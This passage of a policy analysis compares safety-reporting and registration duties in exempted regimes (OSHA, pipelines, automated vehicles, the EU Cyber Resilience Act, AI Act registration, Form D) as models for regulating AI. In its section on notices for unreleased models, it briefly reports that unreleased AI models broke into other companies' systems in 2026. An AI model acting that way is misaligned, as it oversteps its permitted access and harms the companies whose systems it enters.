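The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the United States and normally requires employers to keep a log of injuries. eCFR's *Recording and Reporting Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* exempts any company that had ten or fewer employees throughout the previous calendar year. It also exempts workplaces of any size in certain listed industries, including software publishers, data hosting and scientific research services, so many AI developers are probably exempt.

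OSHA or the Bureau of Labor Statistics can require an exempt employer, in writing, to start keeping a log. This is a useful model for AI law because an authority could impose a burdensome duty on one firm that had given it cause for concern without imposing it on the others.

Every employer that the workplace safety statute covers must still report the worst events. Under eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, the deadline is 8 hours for a death and 24 hours for the other three. The clock starts when the employer or its agent learns of the event and that it was related to work. The employer can phone or use a web form, and has to provide only:

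- the name of the establishment and a contact person;
- the place and time of the incident;
- the type of event, and the number and names of the employees harmed;
- a brief description.

The definitions leave little to judgement. A hospitalisation counts only if a hospital formally admits the worker for care or treatment, and an amputation includes the loss of a fingertip but not a scalping or a chipped tooth. A death counts if it occurs within 30 days of the incident. The regulation states that a report is not an admission of fault.

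Before 2015, employers had to report hospitalisations only if a single incident put three or more workers in hospital. When OSHA investigated a death, it often found a history of serious injuries at the same site. From January 2015 to April 2017, under the broader duty, employers reported 4,185 deaths and 23,282 severe injuries. OSHA carried out 10,475 inspections in response and had employers conduct 14,834 investigations, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018).

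OSHA's former head estimated that employers failed to report perhaps half or more of severe injuries, partly because many small and mid-sized firms had not heard of the rule and others thought they had little to lose by ignoring it. In Massachusetts, health officials compared OSHA's files with workers' compensation data and found that employers had reported 38 of the 120 most serious amputations. Penalties were a weak deterrent, as OSHA's initial fines for late reporting totalled about $5.2 million over 1,865 citations, or roughly $2,800 each. The auditors also found that OSHA should have penalised 17 of the 21 late reports in their sample.

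Michigan provides the best measurement, because its hospitals separately report work injuries to the state. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, matched hospital records with employers' reports by name, date and type of injury. They identified 2,887 workers hospitalised between 2016 and 2018. Employers had reported 1,260 of them, or 43.6%. The rate rose from 42.0% to 45.0% over the three years, a change that was not statistically significant.

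| Employer | Share of hospitalisations reported |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 employees | 32.9% |
| 11 to 249 employees | 47.5% |
| 250 or more employees | 68.4% |
| Manufacturing, all sizes | 64.7% |
| Farming, forestry, fishing and hunting, all sizes | 8.2% |

Even 43.6% may be too high, because the total leaves out workers whom neither the employer nor the hospital reported. Employers had reported 611 (27%) of the 2,238 workers on the hospitals' list. If hospitals were equally likely to miss a worker whether or not the employer had reported them, 27% is the better estimate.

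The smallest firms, which are exempt from keeping a log, reported least. They may have reported less because, without a log, they had no routine for dealing with injuries, or because small firms are common in industries where compliance is poor. The study did not separate these explanations. Larger firms also neglect duties they are not exempt from. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that employers submitted the required annual injury summaries for only 35% of establishments in 2016 and 46% in 2018.

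The Michigan study also casts doubt on whether reporting an accident prompts a firm to fix its cause. State inspectors visited 465 of the workplaces and found that 246 (52.9%) had not corrected the hazard. The share was about 54% at firms that had reported the injury and 51% at firms that had not. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors usually visited the reporting firms within a month, leaving those firms less time to make repairs. But on this evidence, the main benefit of a report is that it may bring an inspector. The inspections led to 608 citations, and the cited firms had to prove that they had corrected the violations.

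### Rural gas pipelines

Gathering pipelines carry natural gas from wells to processing plants or larger pipelines. For a long time, federal safety rules did not cover most of those in rural areas. In November 2021, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration extended federal reporting duties to more than 400,000 miles of these lines. It applied some safety standards to the larger high-pressure lines and put the rest in a new category, "Type R", which is subject only to reporting requirements.

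The operator of a Type R gas line does not have to meet the federal standards for design, corrosion control or maintenance. But it must file an annual report describing its network and report any escape of gas that kills or hospitalizes someone, causes major property damage or exceeds three million cubic feet.

Until these duties began in 2022, the agency had no systematic data on accidents along the exempt lines, so it could not tell whether the exemption was safe. The annual report matters as much as the incident report because it lists how many miles of pipe each operator runs, which lets the agency calculate accidents per mile. The FDA, by contrast, could not calculate a failure rate for staplers from its adverse event reports.

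### Consumer products without a standard

Many consumer products, including most furniture and exercise machines, have been sold in the United States without government approval or a mandatory standard of their own. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act still requires their manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that such a defect or risk exists. If they are unsure, they can normally take up to ten working days to investigate.

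This duty covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, which OSHA's rule does not. But it relies on the firm to judge its own product, and the firm has reasons to delay. Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, began receiving reports in December 2018 of people and objects being pulled under one of its treadmills. By the time it notified the commission, it had more than 150 such reports, including the death of a child. In 2023 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million.

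The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, sets a higher minimum standard for products that no specific EU law covers. The manufacturer must ensure the product is safe, analyse its risks, keep technical documentation for ten years and notify authorities of accidents. Somebody established in the EU must also be responsible for the product, so a foreign toaster maker needs a contact there, unlike the foreign provider of an exempt open-source AI model.

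### Automated vehicles

The US government does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and in June 2021 no federal standard dealt specifically with automated driving. That month, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was in use at the time or in the 30 seconds before.

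NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, injure a pedestrian or set off an airbag. They report minor crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly, and no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because the car was towed.

The first ten months of data, which NHTSA published in 2022, included 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 involving automated driving systems. These figures could not show which system was safer because NHTSA did not collect the miles driven. Tesla's cars also transmit crash data automatically, so the company learned of crashes that its rivals might have missed. Incident counts can therefore make a firm look worse because it monitors its products well.

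The reports were more useful for finding specific defects. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software after four reported crashes in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 driverless cars after an investigation of collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

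Reports can also be misleading. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2024. The car had recorded video that let NHTSA establish what had happened, which the reports alone would not have done.

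### Ultralight aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposes almost no minimum safety duties on ultralights, which are single-seat recreational aircraft. A powered ultralight must weigh less than 254 pounds when empty and carry no more than five gallons of fuel. Under rules dating from 1982, the aircraft needs no registration or airworthiness certificate, and its pilot needs no licence. Pilots must fly only in daylight, avoid flying over crowded areas, and let the FAA inspect the aircraft on request. They do not have to report accidents.

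As a result, there is no official count of ultralights, their flights or their crashes, so nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate. Reports of deaths come mainly from local police, newspapers and enthusiasts. Some owners flew heavier or two-seat machines as if they were exempt, and the FAA created the light-sport aircraft category in 2004 partly to bring these under regulation. Companies have since designed electric multi-rotor aircraft to fit within the weight limit.

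The exemption may still be sensible. An ultralight mostly endangers the person who chose to fly it, and the ban on flying over crowds protects most other people.

### What the exemptions have in common

| Regime | What the exemption or missing standard spares the firm | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Devices exempt from 510(k) | Premarket notification | Registration, listing, labelling, event reports; usually quality-system rules |
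| Class I devices exempt from quality-system rules | Most design and manufacturing controls | Records and complaint files; usually event reports |
| Investigational devices | Premarket approval, registration, ordinary records and reports | Approval of the study; design controls; reports on the study |
| Employers with ten or fewer staff | Routine injury log | Reports of deaths and severe injuries; a log on written request |
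| Type R pipelines | Design and maintenance standards | Annual and incident reports |
| US consumer products without a standard | Product-specific requirements | Reports of serious hazards |
| EU consumer products without a specific law | Product-specific requirements | General safety duty; risk analysis; accident reports; EU contact |
| US automated vehicles | Approval or a standard for the driving system | Crash reports; general vehicle safety law |
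| Ultralights | Certification, registration, pilot licence | Flight rules; inspection on request |

When lawmakers grant an exemption, they mostly give up advance controls (approval, certification and technical standards) and keep duties to provide information after something has gone wrong. But device makers must register before anything happens, and OSHA's exemption lifts routine paperwork rather than approval. These differences follow from the work involved, since registering is a small one-off task while keeping a log takes continual work.

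Registration also makes the later duties enforceable, because the FDA knows who makes exempt devices and can ask a manufacturer why it has never filed a report. OSHA has no comparable way to notice when a roofing firm with six employees fails to make a required report.

### Where the comparison with software is weak

Physical products can be counted or measured. A hospital can tell the FDA how many staplers it bought, and a pipeline operator can measure its pipe. An AI company can count requests to a model that it hosts, but a request might be for a poem or for advice on a drug dose, and the company may replace the model overnight. Nobody can count the uses of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. Regulators would often receive incident reports about AI without the figures needed to calculate incident rates.

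It is also usually clear who made a device or employed an injured worker. With AI, one company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may build it into a product, and the person harmed may deal only with the third. Every product-safety regime above depends on someone knowing both that harm occurred and which product was involved.

The biggest difference is that physical injuries are visible. Michigan's researchers could check employers' reports against hospital records because workers with crushed hands go to hospital. A person wrongly rejected by hiring software may never learn that software was involved, and the rejection leaves no hospital record to check.

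Medical software already shows signs of this problem. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 adverse event reports under product codes for stand-alone medical software between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices. The count omits software built into other equipment. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 823 FDA-cleared devices to 943 reports between 2010 and 2023, an average of just over one per device. Surgical staplers and staples were the subject of more than 41,000 reports in about seven years.

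Medical software may be safer than staplers, and doctors may use it less. But when software misreads a scan, the patient sees what looks like a late diagnosis, and the doctor may have no reason to suspect the software. A duty to report known incidents will produce few reports of such harms, even if every developer obeys it. It should work better when an AI system leaves physical or digital evidence, such as by crashing a car or breaking into another company's computers.

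## Duties that cybersecurity law keeps on lightly regulated actors

Software is closer to AI than staplers or pipelines are, because people can copy it for free, volunteers write much of it, and its failures often go unnoticed. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) is the most useful precedent because its drafters had to decide what to require of people who give software away. The law covers nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026.

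### Three levels for open-source software

A developer who publishes free and open-source software without making money from it has no duties under the CRA. Making money includes charging a price, selling technical support for more than it costs, using the software to draw people to a paid service, and requiring users to provide personal data for purposes unrelated to improving the software. It does not include accepting donations without seeking a profit, or development by a non-profit organisation that spends any surplus on non-profit goals. The law also does not cover people who contribute code to somebody else's project, and a website does not become a distributor just by hosting the code.

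The CRA gives companies that use free software some of the duties that its volunteer developers don't have. A manufacturer that builds a volunteer's component into its product must exercise due diligence on it. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in the component, it must tell the maintainer and, where appropriate, share its fix. The volunteer can ignore the report, but the manufacturer must still make its own product secure.

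The second level is for open-source software stewards. According to GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024), lawmakers added this category after talking to the open-source community. A steward is an organisation, never an individual, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. A typical steward would be a foundation that looks after a web server on which thousands of companies depend. It has to:

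- write and follow a cybersecurity policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities;
- cooperate with the authorities and show them the policy on request;
- report actively exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that it is involved in developing the software;
- report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, and tell users about them.

Authorities cannot fine a steward for any breach of the CRA, but according to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*, they can order it to correct the problem. It is unclear exactly which companies count as stewards. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticizes the Commission's July 2026 guidance for not exempting companies that give a project only incidental support. This uncertainty matters less than it would under a stricter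 regime, because a company that wrongly assumes it is not a steward risks an order rather than a fine.

Commercial manufacturers, including companies that sell open-source software, are at the third level.

| | Non-commercial developer | Steward | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the product | No duty | Policy that encourages secure development | Risk assessment, security requirements, conformity assessment, updates |
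| Exploited vulnerabilities | May report voluntarily | Must report if involved in development | Must report |
| Maximum fine | None | None | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Reporting starts | Not applicable | 11 December 2027 | 11 September 2026 |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has no exemption for small manufacturers. A firm with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets must report like any other, but authorities cannot fine it for missing the first deadline, as they can for later ones. The CRA also requires the national response teams that receive reports to run a helpdesk aimed particularly at small firms.

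### Reporting an exploited vulnerability

A manufacturer must report a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could use, only once it becomes aware that the vulnerability is "actively exploited". This means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without the owner's permission.

If a company that makes video doorbells learns on 1 March 2027 that burglars are using a flaw in its software to switch off cameras, it has 24 hours to send an early warning through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company has to state the type and stage of the notification, its own name, the product and a title for the report. It also has to list the countries where it sells the doorbell, if it knows them, but it does not have to explain the flaw at this stage.

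By 9:00 on Thursday the company must describe in general terms the flaw and how the burglars exploit it, and say what it has done and what customers can do to protect themselves. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, so if the company releases an update on 10 March, the report is due on 24 March. It must cover the severity and impact of the flaw, the details of the update and anything known about the attackers.

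The same steps apply to severe security incidents, such as an intruder planting malicious code in the company's update server, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification, whether or not there is a remedy.

Each report goes to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the company is based. That team passes it on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. The company must also inform affected users, and if it is slow to do so, the CSIRT can inform them itself. Under the CRA, notifying does not by itself increase a company's liability.

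The ongoing burden is low. ENISA advises companies not to register on the platform until they have something to report, so that national teams don't have to check their credentials in advance. But this means authorities have no list on the platform that would let them notice a manufacturer that has never reported anything, whereas the FDA can do this with registered device makers.

### What the first months have shown

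Very little is publicly known so far about how well reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) works. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform opened on time. ENISA does not appear to have published a count of the reports it has received. Its first report on trends is due by September 2028, when the Commission must also assess how well the platform works. Until then, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a low number of reports reflects few attacks or poor compliance.

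There is reason to expect poor compliance at first. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the CRA, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells security products and has an interest in alarming its readers, but the figure fits the poor early compliance among US employers when they had to start reporting severe injuries.

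Companies that do know the rules may have several to follow at once. Chatzitheodorou, in *Four clocks, one incident*, describes how a single incident involving software sold around medical devices can start deadlines under the CRA, data protection law, medical device law and NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services. She thinks the greater risk is that the first filing may become the official account against which authorities judge everything the company says later. This gives companies a reason to include as little in the early warning as the form allows.

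### Old and unfinished software

Like the AI Act, the CRA exempts products that were on the market before its main rules begin, unless someone substantially modifies them. But its reporting duties apply to every product within its scope, whatever its age, so a company that stopped changing its doorbell in 2024 must still report an attack on it in 2030. The AI Act has no such exception, so an old hiring tool that is exempt from the high-risk rules is also exempt from their incident-reporting duty.

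The CRA also lets a company release unfinished software for testing before it has assessed the product's conformity, but only for as long as the test requires. Under a recital, the company should carry out a risk assessment first and follow the security and vulnerability-handling requirements as far as possible. This concerns software that outsiders can download, so it's not an exact parallel to the AI Act's exemption for research inside a laboratory. But it shows that lawmakers can suspend a formal assessment during testing and still expect other precautions.

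Some exemptions in the CRA leave no duties in place. It does not cover software developed exclusively for national security or defence, and its preamble only encourages governments to protect such software at least as well as the products it does cover.

### Small firms under NIS2 and CIRCIA

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, regulates organisations rather than products. Energy companies, hospitals, cloud providers and others must manage their security risks and report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The directive generally applies only to organisations with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both annual turnover and assets. Smaller ones may report voluntarily.

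The size rule has exceptions for services that many others depend on. The law covers providers of domain-name services, which translate web addresses into the numbers computers use, regardless of their size. It also covers any organisation that is its country's only provider of a service essential to society or the economy.

Hosted AI can fall outside both NIS2 and the CRA. A company with 30 employees and €4 million in turnover that offers a chatbot only through a web browser is probably too small for NIS2, and the CRA does not cover stand-alone online services. If an attacker takes over the chatbot, neither law requires a report. The reporting duty in data protection law applies to firms of every size, but only if the attack puts personal data at risk.

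A similar US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), is not yet in force in practice. It requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write rules making organisations report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA's proposed rule, published in April 2024, would cover an organisation in a critical sector if it exceeds the government's definition of a small business in its industry or if it performs certain functions, regardless of size. For example, a small software company would be covered if it knowingly supplied software to the federal government. CISA estimated that 316,244 organisations would be covered, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*.

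Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope and a lighter burden. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and held further public meetings in June 2026. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) took the meetings as a sign that the final rule would differ from the draft (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, and no private company has yet had to report under the law, which is more than four years old.

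A test based on function suits AI better than one based on size, since a tiny team can release a widely used model. But such a test may be hard to write. Under CIRCIA, defining the important functions in sixteen sectors took hundreds of pages and led to arguments over each one. The CRA needs no such list because it covers every manufacturer, with softer penalties for small ones.

### Do disclosure duties change outcomes?

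The best evidence comes from US data breach laws. From 2003, states began to require organisations to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. The notices were meant to let victims protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and to embarrass companies into improving their security.

The states passed data breach disclosure laws at different times, which allowed researchers to compare them. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by a modest 6.1% on average. Many victims never complain, however, and those who do often can't tell how the thief got their details. Notices may also prompt more victims to complain, in which case the estimate understates the laws' effect.

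Later studies broadly agree that breach notification laws have a small average effect. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) examined breaches and identity theft from 2005 to 2017 and found that the laws reduced identity theft slightly. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) compared the laws by their provisions. Laws that only required notices to consumers had little or no effect, while laws that also required organisations to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws with no exception for low-risk breaches seem to have increased reports by about 4%, perhaps because people who receive many trivial notices stop reading them.

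Kesari's results support a duty to report to an authority, with a threshold high enough to exclude trivial events. They don't prove that such a duty would work for AI. A person who learns that a thief has her bank details can freeze her account, but someone who learns that an AI model is faulty may have no similar way to protect herself. The states also chose their own laws, so those that required notice to a regulator may have been stricter with companies in other ways that affected the results.

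### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Outsiders find many vulnerabilities. Publishing a flaw at once would help attackers, but keeping it secret would leave users exposed, so the usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, they agree on a deadline for fixing the flaw, and they publish the details once users can install the fix. If the maker doesn't respond, the finder can go to a coordinator such as a CSIRT, or publish anyway after the deadline. Google's security researchers normally allow 90 days for a fix.

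The threat of publication makes software makers act. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that once a flaw became public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Open-source projects released fixes faster than other makers.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) turns the custom of coordinated vulnerability disclosure into a legal duty. Manufacturers must have a disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reporting flaws, and publish information about a flaw after fixing it. They can hold back the details until users have had a chance to update.

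Mandatory reporting can conflict with the secrecy that disclosure depends on. While lawmakers were negotiating the CRA in 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a 24-hour reporting rule would give governments a store of unfixed flaws that spies could use or criminals could steal. The final text partly addresses this by requiring almost no technical detail in the first report and letting a CSIRT delay passing a report on for security reasons, including during a coordinated disclosure. However, it does not stop the government that first receives a report from using what it learns.

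### Would the steward model suit publishers of AI weights?

Some of these duties would transfer to AI with little change. A foundation that publishes a model's weights can keep a security policy, give a contact address and answer an authority's questions. It can also deal with ordinary software problems. If someone tampers with the files on its server, or a model file turns out to contain hidden code that runs when a user opens it, the foundation can report the problem and replace the files.

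The AI Act currently requires no incident reports on general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. From December 2027, the steward of a small, free image-compression program will have a clearer duty to report attacks than the publisher of a language model below that threshold.

The CRA's definitions would need revising, however. It defines free and open-source software as software whose makers share the source code openly, under a licence that allows everyone to use, change and redistribute it. Many developers publish a model's weights without the training code or data, or forbid certain uses, so their models may not qualify. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid service is making money from the model, so it would be a manufacturer and not a steward. Because a steward must be an organisation, an individual who removes a model's safeguards and uploads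 the result would have no duties, however many people downloaded it.

The reporting sequence also depends on a remedy being available. Users of a vulnerable program want the update because they are the potential victims, and the program can often install it automatically. But the user of a model that can help write attack software may be the attacker, who will keep the old copy even if the publisher takes the weights down or releases a safer version. Under the CRA, the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available, which might never happen for a dangerous capability in weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Lawmakers who copied the sequence would have to set a fixed deadline for the final report, as the CRA does for severe incidents.

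The timing of the duties would also matter more for publishers of model weights. A steward does not have to test anything before release, which is tolerable when someone can fix a mistake afterwards, but released weights cannot be recalled. Testing a powerful model for dangerous abilities costs far more than writing a security policy, so it does not meet the criterion that a duty be cheap when nothing goes wrong, and it would be hard to justify for every small model. Still, reporting after release cannot replace such testing for a model that might be dangerous.

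Early reports would still have some value because others can act on them even when the publisher can't. If criminals are using a model to break into a particular brand of router, the router's maker can fix the flaw. Coordinated disclosure would then have to go from the model's publisher or an authority to the likely targets, giving them a private warning and time to protect themselves before the details become public.

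## Declaring an exemption: notice and registration

The simplest duty to keep for exempt systems is declaring the exemption, which gives the regulator a list like the FDA's register of exempt device makers. The AI Act requires this of providers who rely on Article 6(3), the rule that lets them conclude that a system for a sensitive use is not high-risk. Developers who rely on its research, military or open-source exemptions do not have to tell anyone.

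### The EU procedure

A provider first checks whether its system has a use listed in Annex III. For recruitment, the list covers placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. If the use is listed, the provider decides whether the system meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), such as doing only preparatory work.

Before release, the provider writes down its assessment under Article 6(4), which prescribes no format, and registers in the public EU database under Article 49(2). Entries for policing, migration and some biometric systems go into a section that only authorities can see.

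Authorities can use the register as a starting point for checks. If a national authority suspects that a provider has misclassified its system, Article 80 lets it evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

Registration also simplifies enforcement. Providers must normally register a hiring tool whether it is high-risk or exempt, so an authority that finds an unregistered one has found a breach without deciding whether the tool is high-risk. This does not help when a provider denies that its product is a hiring tool, because systems outside Annex III do not need to be registered.

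In practice, the duty to register an exempted system begins on 2 December 2027. The 2026 amendments postponed Article 6 but not the registration duty in Article 49, and providers cannot rely on the exemption in Article 6(3) until Article 6 applies. Because providers must register a system before putting it on the market, they will apparently never need to register systems already on sale by that date.

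### The dispute over registration

In autumn 2025 the Commission asked for ideas on simplifying EU digital law, and several businesses complained about having to register exempt systems. The EAIF (2025), which represents European AI companies, argued that registration was unnecessary once Article 6(3) had exempted a system.

The Commission agreed. Its proposal of 19 November 2025 would have deleted the duty and required providers only to write the assessment and show it to authorities on request.

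Deleting the duty would save companies an estimated €148,500 a year, about one two-thousandth of the lowest estimate for the whole package of AI amendments (€297.2 million). The European Commission's staff paper started with 222,750 companies that use AI. It assumed that a third of them also develop it, that 10% of those have high-risk applications, and that at most 20% of that group could use the exemption. This left 1,485 companies, each saving €100 a year.

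The paper treats 1,485 as a maximum, but its starting figure counts only companies with at least ten employees, which leaves out many start-ups. Even if ten times as many companies had to register, the cost would be about €1.5 million a year.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the deletion in January 2026. They warned that it would give providers a reason to claim the exemption wrongly to avoid public scrutiny (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith, they also said that deletion would slow the authorities' response to problems and make it harder for customers to check what they were buying, and that the savings would be marginal.

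The incentive argument for a register is persuasive because, without one, a provider who wrongly claimed the exemption would only have to write a memo that authorities might never request.

Parliament and Council negotiators kept the registration duty in the text they agreed on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July. Its preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but says the form should be simpler.

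The regulation therefore deleted two of the nine points in Annex VIII, section B, which lists what a provider must enter. Point 7 required a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 required a list of the EU countries where the system was available.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network and eight other groups, argues that the Act already gives providers wide discretion, and that the shorter entry makes it harder for regulators, researchers and the people affected to check how providers use that discretion. The paper objects that the public entry no longer includes the reasons for the exemption. This is slightly too strong, because point 6 still requires the provider to name the condition it relies on, though no longer to explain in the entry why the system meets it.

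The preamble gives no separate reason for dropping either field, but there are practical reasons to drop both. Online software can reach a new country any day, so providers would have to keep updating point 9. The full reasoning behind point 7 is in the written assessment, which authorities can still demand, and competitors might dispute a public summary.

The Commission published no estimate for the shorter form. If the two fields took up half of the 2.5 hours it allowed for registration, removing them would save each company about €50. The case for dropping point 7 is the weaker of the two, since a provider could have copied a few sentences from an assessment it must write anyway.

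### What a public entry shows: a hiring tool

Suppose a Belgian company sells a tool that puts job applications into a standard layout and marks those with missing documents. The company concludes that the tool only does preparatory work for a recruiter's decision. The table compares what the company would have entered on the original form with what it must enter now.

| Point | Example entry | Still required? |
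|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Names and contact details of the company and of anyone filing or acting for it | Yes |
| 4 | Trade name and version of the tool | Yes |
| 5 | Purpose: standardises job applications and marks incomplete ones | Yes |
| 6 | Condition relied on: preparatory task | Yes |
| 7 | Grounds: the tool does not rate applicants, and a recruiter reads every application | No |
| 8 | Status: on the market | Yes |
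| 9 | Countries: Belgium, France, Poland | No |

A journalist in Warsaw hears that employers using the tool never open the applications it marks as incomplete. Under the original form, she could have confirmed that the company sold the tool in Poland and compared its statement that a recruiter reads every application with what recruiters told her. Now she can see only that the company considers the tool preparatory. She can ask for the assessment, but the company doesn't have to provide it.

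The Polish authority loses less, because it can demand the assessment. But it can no longer search the register for exempt tools on sale in Poland, and would have to write to each provider instead. With a couple of thousand entries, that is tedious but possible. A rejected applicant could not learn from either version of the form whether a particular employer used the tool, because this part of the register has never listed customers.

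### Form D

The United States has long required a similar notice from companies that raise money privately. A company that sells shares or other securities must normally register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information about its business. Regulation D exempts several kinds of offering, most importantly those aimed mainly at wealthy or professional investors. A company that uses one of these exemptions must file a notice called Form D within 15 days of its first sale.

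The form asks for:

- the company's name, address, directors and executive officers;
- the exemption it relies on;
- the amount it is raising and has already sold;
- the number of investors so far;
- payments to salespeople and company insiders.

Filing Form D is free, the SEC estimates it takes about four hours, and anyone can read the notices online. Like the EU's shortened form, Form D records which exemption a company relies on but not why it qualifies. Many states also require a copy when a company sells to their residents, so state regulators learn that it is selling there. National regulators in the EU would have received the same information under the deleted point 9.

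A company that lies to investors in an exempt offering is liable for fraud just as it would be in a registered one, whether or not it filed the notice. The EU's register has weaker safeguards against false statements. The AI Act sets a specific fine for misleading an authority in reply to a request, but this does not expressly cover a false entry in the register. Member states can set penalties for other breaches, and a general rule against knowingly false entries would be easy to add.

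Form D is weak because a company that fails to file it keeps its exemption. The company can lose the right to use Regulation D only if a court has already issued an order against it for failing to file. Some start-ups skip the notice to keep their fundraising secret, and SEC economists have estimated that companies might skip it for as many as a tenth of eligible offerings. In 2013 the SEC proposed barring non-filers from the exemption for a year, but it never adopted the rule. It occasionally brings cases for failure to file, as it did in December 2024 against two private companies and an investment adviser.

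Article 6(3) works the same way, since whether a system is high-risk depends on what it does, not on whether the provider registered it. Making the exemption conditional on registration would push more firms to register, but a small firm that forgot to register would then face the whole high-risk regime. A modest fine for late filing would be more proportionate.

### Notices for unreleased models

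Authorities can learn of a hiring tool when somebody sells it, but they may not learn of a model that stays inside a laboratory. After unreleased models broke into other companies' systems in 2026, it became harder to argue that authorities need to know only about models on the market. Several governments and scholars had already considered a notice for large training runs.

Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large models in 2023. In October that year, President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to inform the federal government. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, including companies' plans for the next six months. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the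 department never finalized the rule.

The EU has part of such a system. Companies must notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and this duty can apply before training ends. But a company that does not plan to release a model could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission, because the Act's definition leaves out models used only for research.

A serious objection to these notices is that competitors could use the date and size of a training run to work out when to expect a new model and how much computing power its developer has. A notice could instead state a range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 operations, and cover all of a developer's runs in a quarter. Covering a whole quarter would also avoid the need to define a single training run, which is difficult when a laboratory runs thousands of experiments and keeps training the same model for months.

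Security is a harder problem, because a government list of the most valuable unreleased models would attract spies. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept security information about chemical plants. Under the Commerce Department's proposal, companies would have reported how they protected their model weights, which would have created a similar target. A notice does not need those details or the location of the weights. It could be limited to the developer's name, the exemption it relies on, the range of training compute, whether the models can reach the internet, and a contact who can be reached at any hour.

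Critics also fear that a notice will turn into a licence. The fear has some basis, since China's filing system for public chatbots requires a security assessment and in practice works as an approval. To prevent that, a law could state that a notice takes effect on receipt and that the authority has no power to reject it.

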